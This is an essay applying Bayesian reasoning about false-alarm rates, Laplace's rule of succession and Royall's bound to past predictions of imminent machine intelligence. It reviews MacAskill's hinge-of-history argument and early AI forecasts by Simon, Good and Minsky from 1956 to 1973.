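# Past false alarms of imminent machine intelligence, and how far they weaken today's evidence

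## Why signs of imminent AI might be misleading

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, leading researchers have more than once wrongly predicted that machines would match humans at almost everything within a couple of decades. Many informed people now expect such machines again. In *Import AI 458*, an issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark (2026) wondered how to get used to "living through the singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence starts to outrun human understanding. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems, so he sees evidence that outsiders do not, but he also has the ordinary human reasons for thinking that his own work matters a great deal.

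How much a statement like his should persuade someone who knows about the earlier disappointments depends on how often such statements, and the other things that make them persuasive, appear when machine intelligence is not imminent.

Here, a sign means any observation that people offer as evidence that machine intelligence is near, such as an expert's forecast, a startling demonstration, a surge of investment or a measured trend. A false alarm is a period in which signs convinced informed people that machine intelligence was near, but it did not arrive within the time they gave. The signs in such a period were misleading evidence, meaning evidence that favours a false hypothesis. Evidence can be misleading without fraud or stupidity, as when a healthy patient tests positive for a disease even though the laboratory did everything right.

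Most older forecasts concern human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines able to do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Other forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a change on this scale, in which AI speeds up research enough to pack a century of technological progress into a few years. Either could happen without the other. Machines might transform science while still failing at many jobs, or match people at everything but spread slowly. A failed forecast of human-level machine intelligence is therefore slightly indirect evidence about forecasts of transformative AI. It is still useful, because people have mostly argued for both from the same kinds of sign.

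### Weighing a sign

The probability that someone gives to a claim before counting a piece of evidence is the prior. The probability after counting it is the posterior. The step from one to the other is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' theorem, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists as the Odds Ratio Rule, then amounts to one multiplication:

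posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For a medical test, it is the rate of positive results among the sick divided by the rate among the healthy. For a sign of transformative AI, it is the hit rate (the probability of seeing the sign when transformative AI is near) divided by the false-alarm rate (the probability of seeing it when transformative AI is not near).

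An example with invented numbers shows how past false alarms weaken new evidence. A woman gives a 10% probability to transformative AI within twenty years, which is odds of 1 to 9. Many leading researchers then announce that they expect it within twenty years. She thinks there was an 80% chance of such announcements if they are right and a 20% chance if they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, and her odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. Her probability has roughly tripled, but she should still think the claim more likely false than true. If she then reads some history and decides that researchers talk this way 40% of the time when they are wrong, the same announcements have a likelihood ratio of only 2, and her odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. The false-alarm rate limits how much any sign can raise her odds, because the chance of seeing the sign when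 the claim is true cannot exceed 100%.

The same arithmetic applies to scientific experiments. Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, looked at results that just reach the usual standard of proof, a p-value of 0.05, which means that chance alone would give a result at least this extreme one time in twenty. Under reasonable assumptions, such a result has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 to 3.4 in favour of a real effect. They suggest that in psychology the prior odds that a tested effect is real may be about 1 to 10. If so, the odds after a "significant" result are still roughly 3 to 1 against the effect being real.

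### The hinge of history

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) applied this way of thinking to a much larger claim, fellow philosopher Derek Parfit's 2011 remark that "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit never really argued for it. MacAskill wanted to know whether it was likely to be true because the answer affects when altruists should spend their money. An altruist who cares about the very long run can spend now or invest the money for someone to spend later. At a real return of 5%, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in two hundred years, so spending now makes sense only if now is a special time.

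He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. His version of the hinge-of-history claim is that people alive today are among the most influential (for example, in the top million) of an astronomically large number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill identifies two views of the world that would make this true. One is that humanity is passing through a short, unusually dangerous period, which began with nuclear weapons and will end when people grow wiser or spread to other planets. The other is that somebody will soon build a machine far more intelligent than people, and that the goals of the machine, or of whoever controls it, will then permanently determine the future. MacAskill associates the second view with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. Bostrom wrote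 in 2014 that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century".

MacAskill argues against both pictures with a prior based on Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says to start by reasoning as if you were a random draw from everyone who will ever exist. Before looking at any evidence, a given Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. MacAskill applies the same rule to the chance of being among the million most influential people in all of history. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so even with only a billion people in each century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. If humanity also settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, the total reaches a trillion trillion, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a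 royal flush three times running. MacAskill is willing to assume a much smaller future of a hundred trillion people, which raises the prior to 1 in 100 million. Other philosophers dispute this approach, including Mogensen (2022), who objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the prior is tiny only because MacAskill builds a vast future into the claim.

Raising this generous prior to a modest posterior of 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, of about 10 million by MacAskill's estimate (11 million if calculated strictly in odds). He notes that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive", and that a clinical trial that barely passes the usual significance threshold gets about 3, a figure from Benjamin and colleagues. In 2020, he thought the case for a hinge of history consisted of informal arguments that were not based on data, and mostly not on extrapolated trends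 or well-understood mechanisms either. He also thought few outsiders had tried hard to find flaws in them. He saw no reason why such arguments should count for much more than one decent trial, let alone three million times more.

A footnote in MacAskill's paper misdefines the Bayes factor in a way that could confuse a careful reader. It gives the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence, which is the posterior odds. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it. In the example of the announcements, the footnote's formula gives 4/9 and the correct one gives 4. The mistake doesn't affect MacAskill's figure of 10 million. He could only have reached that figure with the correct definition, because a posterior of 1 in 10 has odds of 1 to 9 whatever the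 prior.

### Why some unlikely things are fishy

A very low prior is not enough by itself to reject a claim, because people routinely overcome such priors just by looking. MacAskill gives the example of a shuffled pack of cards dealt face up. The order had a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone looking at the cards should believe that this is the order.

If the cards came out in perfect order, the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on, the sequence would be exactly as improbable from a well-shuffled pack as the other one. But people would conclude that the pack was never shuffled. If there was one chance in a thousand that the dealer forgot to shuffle, and forgetting would very probably leave the cards in order, then a forgotten shuffle is a more likely explanation than a lucky one by a factor of around 10^65.

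MacAskill calls the second deal "fishy". An outcome is fishy if it is unlikely and some other explanation, not wildly improbable itself, would make it unsurprising. Of the two deals, only the perfect one has such an explanation, and it is an obvious one.

The hinge-of-history claim, he thinks, is like the perfect deal, and the rival explanation is that the people who believe it are reasoning badly. There are ordinary ways for this to happen. Events of one's own day are vivid, while the past seems settled and the future has no details yet. And people who want the world to take some danger more seriously have a motive, perhaps an unconscious one, to find the arguments for the danger convincing. MacAskill counts himself among them. If bad reasoning is fairly common and often makes a period look like the hinge of history, then a person to whom the present looks that way should suspect the reasoning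 first. He concludes that the evidence for the claim is "almost certainly a false positive". (He has since shifted: 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, headed part of a later interview with him "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".)

The weak point is his evidence that the reasoning is bad. He admits that the argument is only as strong as one's doubts about human judgement in this area. He bases those doubts on experience, saying that people have no good record of judging the importance of events and "some track record of being badly wrong". His only historical case is the Chinese statesman Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". This is an odd example of misjudgement, because Qin did conquer them, in 221 BC, and the unification of China was an important event.

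MacAskill was more open about this gap in an earlier draft, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He listed technologies whose dangers people had exaggerated, including nuclear power, the train, the bicycle and genetically modified crops, but not AI. In a note, he called these examples "just anecdotes" and wished someone would properly investigate how often people overreact to new technology and how often they underreact. He also guessed that one in a hundred ordinary periods would look like the hinge of history to the people living in them.

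Predictions about AI are one part of this record that someone could count. Named people made them in print, often with a date attached, and many of those dates have passed. The predictions also concern the same technology that is at issue today. If informed people have wrongly predicted imminent AI every decade or so, their present conviction is poor evidence. If they have rarely done so, MacAskill's general suspicion loses much of its force in the case of AI, where it matters most.

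### Three claims that people run together

People who write about AI easily conflate the claims that AI is advancing fast, that transformative AI is near, and that our time is uniquely influential. Before counting past false alarms, it helps to specify which of these claims the count could weaken.

Comparing this year's systems with earlier ones shows whether AI is advancing fast, and old forecasts have little bearing on that question. During a false alarm, programs may have been improving quickly, and observers may have been wrong only about how far there was left to go.

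The claim that transformative AI is near is a prediction about timing, so the historical record is directly relevant. Earlier researchers made similar predictions on similar grounds, and enough time has passed to check them. Their failures are some evidence of how often forecasts, demonstrations and spending booms turn out to be false alarms.

The claim that our time is uniquely influential because of AI requires much more than transformative AI being near. Its arrival would also have to settle matters for a very long time, and people alive now would have to be able to steer it better than later generations could. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill counts a time as influential only if it is pivotal and people living then can do something about it. A band of hunter-gatherers might have lived at a turning point for the whole species, but if they had no means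 of knowing it, they had no influence in his sense. Our time could also be uniquely influential for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the danger of engineered plagues, and then failed AI forecasts would not count against the claim.

Mixing up the last two claims can lead people to demand too much evidence that transformative AI is near, because the prior of 1 in 100 million belongs only to the claim about influence. That prior comes from counting future people, which doesn't measure how soon engineers will build a given machine. Somebody who gives transformative AI a 10% chance within twenty years does not need evidence worth a factor of 10 million to take it seriously, since a factor of 9 would bring them to even odds.

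MacAskill argues that anyone who finds the hinge-of-history claim too improbable must also reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story about AI, since the story implies the claim. The logic is sound, but the story combines three claims, which are that superintelligent machines will arrive within decades or centuries, that their arrival will decide everything afterwards, and that an enormous future will follow if it goes well. Someone who finds the whole story too improbable must reject at least one of these claims, but not necessarily the one about timing.

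## How a false-alarm rate limits the strength of evidence

Many signs could not provide even the likelihood ratio of 9 that would bring a 10% probability to even odds. If h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then, since h can't be more than 1,

likelihood ratio = h / f ≤ 1 / f

If a sign appears in 40% of the periods when transformative AI is not near, seeing it can multiply the odds that transformative AI is near by at most 2.5, even if the sign always appears when transformative AI is near. A sign can multiply those odds by 9 only if it appears in at most one in nine of the periods when transformative AI is not near.

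Combining several signs can raise this limit. Three signs with a false-alarm rate of 40% each would together multiply the odds of imminent machine intelligence by up to 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 16, if they occurred independently of one another. But a striking demonstration attracts investors, their money pays for more demonstrations, and both make researchers bolder in their forecasts. If the three signs always occur together, they are no stronger as evidence than one of them, and the false-alarm rate that matters is the rate for all three together.

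### Estimating the rate from a short record

People have to estimate f from the past. Suppose n periods have passed without transformative AI and the sign appeared in k of them. The obvious estimate is k/n, which fails when k is zero because it implies that false alarms are impossible and that the next sign would be infinitely strong evidence.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a better answer in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). If something has happened every time so far, he put the probability that it will happen again at the number of times plus one, divided by the number of times plus two. The general version, known as the rule of succession, is

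f ≈ (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Darts thrown at random at a line from 0 to 1 show where the extra 1 and 2 come from. The first dart's position is the unknown rate f. Each later dart represents one period, and counts as an alarm if it lands to the left of the first. After n periods, n + 1 darts divide the line into n + 2 gaps, and k + 1 of those gaps are to the left of the first dart. For someone who knows only the order of the darts, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap.

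If a sign appeared in three of ten decades, the rule gives a false-alarm rate of 4/12, so the sign's likelihood ratio is at most 3. If it appeared in none, the rate is 1/12 and the limit is 12. In general, a record of n periods without a false alarm supports a likelihood ratio of at most n + 2. Supporting a ratio of 100 in this way would take 98 decades without a false alarm.

The real rate could be much lower than 1/12, or higher, and a person who can't tell has to average over the possibilities, as the rule does. The result depends somewhat on her starting assumptions. The rule treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, and a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 would raise the limit for ten decades without a false alarm from 12 to 22. The limit also depends on the length of each period. Counting the same ten decades as a hundred years would raise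 it to 102, but this would be valid only if each year were a fresh trial, and enthusiasm about a technology tends to last for several years once it starts.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and concluded that the odds of the sun rising tomorrow were 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds were "incomparably greater" for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise and saw that nothing was about to stop it.

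The same is true of signs of imminent AI. Anyone who claims much more than n + 2 for a sign needs to understand why it would be rare if transformative AI were not near. Suppose a machine had done a hundred different office jobs for a year, with nobody correcting its work. That would be strong evidence that human-level machine intelligence was close, even without a thousand years of records, because it's hard to see how a machine far from that level could do the work. But an expert could easily feel in any decade that the field had reached a turning point, so we have to judge the strength of that sign mostly from the historical record.

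### Royall's bound on misleading evidence

The 1/f limit covers a sign that either appears or doesn't. A more general result covers evidence of any kind. If a hypothesis is false, the probability of getting evidence that favours it by a likelihood ratio of r or more is at most 1/r. People often associate this result with the statistician Richard Royall, who proved it in a 1997 book, but *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) traces it to work from 1963.

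The proof starts with the set of all possible outcomes that have a likelihood ratio of at least r. Each outcome is at least r times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, so the whole set is too. The set's probability can't be more than 1 if the hypothesis is true, so it can't be more than 1/r if the hypothesis is false.

Misleading evidence can still be common. *How likely am I to be misled?* (Pruss, 2012) describes a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100 and slightly favours 1, picking it 2% of the time instead of 1%. Someone who runs it once to test whether it is fair will get a different number 98% of the time, and any such number is evidence that the machine is fair. She will almost certainly be misled, but only by a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. Being badly misled is much less likely. If she starts at even odds, no experiment has more than an 11% chance of lowering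 her probability for the true hypothesis to 10% or less.

The bound holds even for people who keep looking until they find the evidence they want. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), a paper on planning medical studies, makes this point about researchers who check their data after every observation. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes Royall as saying that an unscrupulous researcher looking for strong evidence for a false hypothesis will probably be "eternally frustrated". This matters for AI because people follow AI news every day and speak up when something impresses them.

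Suppose, with invented numbers, that in three of six past decades well-informed people thought they had 100-to-1 evidence that transformative AI was near, and that they were wrong each time. If their figures had been right, each decade would have had at most a 1% chance of producing such misleading evidence. The chance of this happening in three of the six decades would be about 1 in 50,000 if the decades were independent, and no more than 1 in 50 even if they were not.

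Their figures were much more likely to be wrong. As Pruss stresses, the bound applies only if people have the right probabilities for the evidence under each hypothesis. These people evidently thought their evidence would be very rare if transformative AI were far away, when it was actually common. If someone today announces 100-to-1 evidence, with the figure reached in the same way, the rule of succession gives a false-alarm rate of (3 + 1)/(6 + 2), or one half, so the announcement is at most 2-to-1 evidence.

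The first of two objections to this conclusion is that the bound applies to one observer, while history has many. If a thousand people each had separate evidence, about ten of them could be misled by a factor of 100 in any decade without anyone having made a mistake, and a historian who quotes only the most excited people will find those ten. This is a good reason to count what informed people generally believed and not just the boldest forecasts. But people in the same field mostly see the same demonstrations and read the same papers, so their evidence is not separate enough for the objection to hold fully.

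The other explanation is that the likelihood ratios really were large, but favoured theories that nobody had much reason to believe beforehand. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a blog post critical of Royall's approach, discusses his example of this. Somebody shuffles what looks like an ordinary pack, turns over the top card and finds the ace of diamonds. This was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and had a 1 in 52 chance if the pack is normal, so the likelihood ratio is 52 in favour of the trick pack. Had the card been the four of clubs, the same argument would have favoured a pack of 52 fours of clubs. The critics complain that this reasoning will always find strong evidence against a normal pack. Royall replied that the evidence really is strong, but does not overcome a very low prior.

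Royall's reply is right about the trick pack of aces, but few people care about that exact pack. If the question is whether this is a trick pack of some kind, and every kind is equally likely, then the ace of diamonds had a 1 in 52 chance either way and the card is no evidence. Someone who looks at the latest advances and then devises a theory that they are the last step before human-level machine intelligence may be doing the equivalent of picking the trick pack after seeing the card. The theory fits the advances perfectly because he built it to, and he could have built another one for different advances.

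### When the reasoning itself may be at fault

So far, f has measured how often something happens in the world, such as a surge in investment. MacAskill suspects that people who see a hinge of history are reasoning badly, and that possibility separately limits how strong the evidence can be.

Suppose there is a probability e that our methods are flawed in a way that would make us find the case for imminent transformative AI compelling whatever the truth. Then if transformative AI is not near, the probability that the case seems compelling is at least e. If it is near, that probability is at most 1. So the likelihood ratio for "the case seems compelling to us" is at most 1/e.

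Suppose that, if our methods are sound, a careful argument would seem compelling 90% of the time when transformative AI is near and only 0.1% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio would then be 900. But if there is a 5% chance that our methods are unsound and would make the argument seem compelling either way, the probabilities become 90.5% and about 5.1%, and the ratio falls to about 18. Improving the argument further would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining false alarms come from the unsound methods.

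False alarms also limit the strength of DNA evidence. Suppose two people's profiles match by coincidence one time in a billion, but sample mix-ups in the laboratory produce a false match one time in a thousand. A reported match is then only about 1,000 times more likely if the DNA came from the same person than if it didn't, not a billion times. A jury that hears only the coincidence rate will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

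Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a closely related argument about disasters. When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's reasoning is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

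Published research gives some evidence of how often experts make mistakes. Journals had formally retracted only about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but a statistical model suggested that the figure would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. These figures aren't estimates of e, because many of the errors in the sample were slips in rounding or copying that may not have changed anyone's conclusions, and a flawed argument doesn't always push people towards the same answer. But it would be surprising if people who argue about when transformative AI will arrive were much more reliable than biomedical researchers, who can repeat an experiment rather than wait what may be decades to find out whether their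 methods work.

A second argument can raise this limit if it doesn't share the faults of the first. Ord and colleagues point out that two independent arguments are less likely to be flawed together than either is alone. If each has a 5% chance of seeming compelling whatever the truth, the chance that both do is 1 in 400, so the limit rises from 20 to 400. The gain is smaller if the arguments aren't fully independent. If an economist arguing from growth data and an engineer arguing from test scores work in the same city, have the same friends and began with the same hunch, the limit may still be close to 20, even though their arguments look separate.

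### What detailed data can add

People who think today's evidence is strong can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that crude summaries, such as "AI seems to be booming", have high false-alarm rates. The details behind such a summary may be much more informative.

A forensic examiner comparing two marks, such as fingerprints, can summarize the comparison as a single similarity score and calculate a likelihood ratio from that score alone. *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence* (2020) compares this ratio with the one the full data would give. If the marks have the same source, the full ratio is unlikely to be much smaller than the score-based one, but the paper's method doesn't limit how much larger it could be. If the marks have different sources, the full ratio is unlikely to be much larger.

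As an example with invented numbers, suppose a boom always occurs when transformative AI is near and occurs 40% of the time when it isn't. A boom alone then multiplies the odds that transformative AI is near by 2.5. Now suppose machines pass a demanding test of ordinary paid work in 60% of periods when transformative AI is near and in 1% of other periods, always during a boom. A boom in which they pass the test multiplies the odds by 60, and one in which they don't multiplies the odds by 40/39, which barely changes them. The details can therefore weaken the case as well as strengthen it, and it is cheating to use them only when they help.

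More data can also make strong misleading evidence much rarer than Royall's bound allows. The bound allows a misleading likelihood ratio of 100 or more up to 1% of the time. For large samples, a formula in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* puts the worst case at about 0.12%. But the formula assumes many independent observations, such as patients in a trial, and a thousand test scores from one AI boom may all have the same cause.

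The weak point of the reply is its 1% false-alarm rate. If the test is new, there is no long record of machines failing it in earlier booms. Those booms can still be counted as free of false alarms if their machines would obviously have failed the test, but a handful of booms supports a likelihood ratio of only their number plus two. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 60 requires a convincing account of why machines could hardly pass unless transformative AI were near.

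Every boom also has some feature that earlier ones lacked, so it matters whether anyone chose the test beforehand. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who said that a good theory makes many testable predictions, preferably ones that are "less probable were the theory not true". If someone writes down such a prediction about AI years in advance and it comes true, that should count for much more than a feature people notice afterwards and call decisive. The limit of 1/e still applies to the judgement that the test is good, but a public prediction with a clear result leaves much less room for bad reasoning than a general impression does.

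### Why every past alarm was false

Anyone who asks whether transformative AI is near will find that every earlier alarm was false, even if they ask the day before it arrives. If one of those alarms had been true, transformative AI would already be here and nobody would be asking. The record of false alarms therefore does not by itself show that the current alarm is probably false too.

The record of past alarms can't be treated as a sample that might have included true ones. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations at our stage of technology, and a sign that always appears when transformative AI is near and appears 10% of the time when it is not. If transformative AI is near in 10 of the civilisations, there are 10 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only 9% of the alarms are true. If it is near in 500, there are 500 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 91% are true. The false-alarm rate is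 the same in both cases, and either way every civilisation looking back at its own history sees only alarms that failed.

We can learn about f from the record because f is defined for periods when transformative AI was not near, and those are the periods we have. But the most recent years are a problem, because some forecasts can't be judged yet. For example, nobody can yet count a 2015 forecast as a false alarm if it gave a date of 2040.

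The hit rate can't be estimated from the historical record, because it concerns periods when transformative AI was near, and the record contains none. It might be close to 1, as the 1/f limit generously assumes, or much lower, for instance if companies close to success kept quiet about it. To estimate it, people have to use evidence from other technologies that did arrive, such as aeroplanes or nuclear weapons, and then argue about whether AI is similar.

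Someone who had been watching since the first alarm could learn a bit more from the failures. If she had expected half of all alarms to be true, three false ones in a row had only a one in eight chance, and she should lower her estimate. But this depends on her initial guess, and she has learned only that transformative AI didn't come early, which belongs in her prior for the present decade. If she has already lowered that prior because of the long wait, she shouldn't discount the latest alarm again for the same reason. She should still ask how often such alarms go off when nothing is coming.

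## The first wave of optimism, 1956 to 1973

The first false alarm began almost as soon as artificial intelligence had a name. In the summer of 1956, about twenty researchers visited a workshop at Dartmouth College, most of them briefly. The workshop's proposal, which the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in his talk *Artificial Intelligence*, rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Four of the attendees, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, later founded the three leading AI laboratories in the United States. All four were among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Outsiders in the 1960s had good reason to ask them how soon machines would think.

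### What an observer could have seen

Newell and Simon conceived a program, the Logic Theorist, in December 1955, according to *Allen Newell*, a biography from the National Academies Press. It looked for proofs in logic by trial and error, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which steps to try. "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine," Simon announced. The program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

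This looked like a large step, because proving theorems was something clever people did. But in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without any heuristics. The theorems were easier for a computer than they looked, and proving them didn't require anything much like human thinking.

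In July 1958, the *New York Times* reported on the perceptron under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had modelled the machine on the brain's network of nerve cells, and he trained it to recognise simple patterns instead of giving it rules. It had 400 light sensors and filled a room, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman*. Another headline called it an "Embryo of Computer Designed to Read and Grow Wiser". Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes Rosenblatt as claiming that people could build brains that would reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be "conscious of their existence". He was describing a possibility and gave no date, so this was not really a forecast, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken it for one.

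Game-playing programs improved quickly too. By 1955, Arthur Samuel's program played decent checkers, and a later version, which learned from experience, beat a former Connecticut champion. A computer can look as many as twenty moves ahead in checkers because captures are compulsory and the pieces block each other, but the possibilities in chess multiply much too fast for that. Still, a chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board in 1956, and a year later another program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board.

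Chess mattered to these researchers because they thought that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that people could find them in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other things. This account comes from a 1983 book by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, which Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in his review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. On that view, a program that played chess well would be excellent evidence that general intelligence was close. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that somebody should have noticed all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise unexceptional. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could do nothing except play chess.

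The most convincing demonstration came late in the wave, when Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. The program answered typed English questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table and obeyed typed commands by moving the blocks with a simulated robot arm. It could correctly answer whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever was supporting it. It could also explain its actions, and when a pronoun was ambiguous, it typed out which block it had matched to the pronoun.

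In *Shrdlu*, Ben-Avi describes SHRDLU as three programs working together, and considers the flexible way they did so to be new. SHRDLU could work out a sentence's grammar and meaning at the same time, whereas a simpler system would have finished the grammar first. For example, the command "put the pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings, depending on whether the pyramid is already on the block, and the program could check the table to see which made sense. Each verb was a small program, so "pick up" stood for an exact series of operations.

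All this depended on the blocks having only a few shapes, colours and positions. Winograd could therefore write down everything that mattered about them, and the computer never had too many possibilities to search through, but nobody knew how to do the same for a kitchen.

SHRDLU's builders knew how simple the program was. The blog post *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* suggests that, because the program seemed to understand English, they mistakenly concluded that understanding must be simple. The post argues that this conclusion was reasonable at the time, because the main evidence against it came later, when the method failed on harder problems.

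But the famous dialogue was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it showed the program at its best and readers could not tell how often it failed. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh recounts that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the dialogue, and that the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even in its world of blocks. A question that resembled one in the script would probably get an answer, but others might not. Winograd recalled pressure to produce something he could demonstrate, but none at all to make it usable.

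### What the pioneers predicted

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, later published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He said there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

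The next year, Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw wrote that this would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat their chess program in 35 moves. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection from someone who had read about the program and laughed at the chess prediction because he "knew too much about chess", though hindsight may have influenced his memory.

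Simon's most famous prediction dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people who quote this exaggerate it. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs involving rough physical surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and dealing with others face to face. So Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting anything like human-level machine intelligence.

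The passage doesn't support this doubt very well. Comparative advantage is about who should do which job, and people can have it even if machines are better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still pays him to type, because typing for an hour would take an hour away from surgery. Simon himself drew this distinction, saying that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work but that people would "economically" still do some of it. He was just as bold in another passage from 1960, which Haigh quotes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, also in *Communications of the ACM*. Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" people would have the technical ability to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" with machines.

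Simon expected human-level machines by about 1980, but the context of his forecast shows that he did not expect them to transform the world. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more of maintaining the system that did it. His prediction was therefore not a failed forecast of transformative AI.

In 1959, I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which people handed every scientific problem over to machines and no longer needed to work. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant between about 1972 and 1989. His estimate assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought only more likely than not.

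In 1962, Good predicted an intelligent machine by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would be expensive but possible, and getting from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would cost only a little more. By 1970, his date was "c. 1994 ± 10", so the predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Good was responding to the lack of progress, and his later range was wider, but the end of that range, 2004, has also passed.

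Minsky's early statements were less specific. In 1961, when he was 33, he said "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". They had not done so when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes it hard to say he was wrong. In 1967 he made a much firmer prediction, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the date would fall in the 1990s.

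Minsky probably never made the best-known prediction attributed to him. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away, and that a few months after reaching genius level its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw the article, and wrote a long rebuttal. Years later, he said Darrach had made the quotation up.

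Darrach's article gives plenty of reason to believe Minsky. Darrach misspells Shakey throughout, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the laboratory was changing computers during Darrach's visits and never demonstrated anything to him, yet Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office. Minsky's own memory is less useful. He recalled agreeing at the time with McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977, or of Minsky repeating it before 1981.

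The quotation therefore shouldn't count as a forecast by Minsky. Nor should the reply of the other researchers in the article, who reportedly thought his date a little early and said "give us 15 years", since Darrach is the only witness for that too. But readers of *Life* had no way of knowing this. To them, the article was a sign that human-level machine intelligence was near, and it could mislead them even if the quotation was invented.

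### Warnings at the time

Informed critics opposed the predictions from the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, admitted that he was no expert on computers, then described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky said that he doubted it, but that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. (A 2015 smartphone was about three million times faster.) He also offered bets on what the 704 would eventually be able to read, and Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

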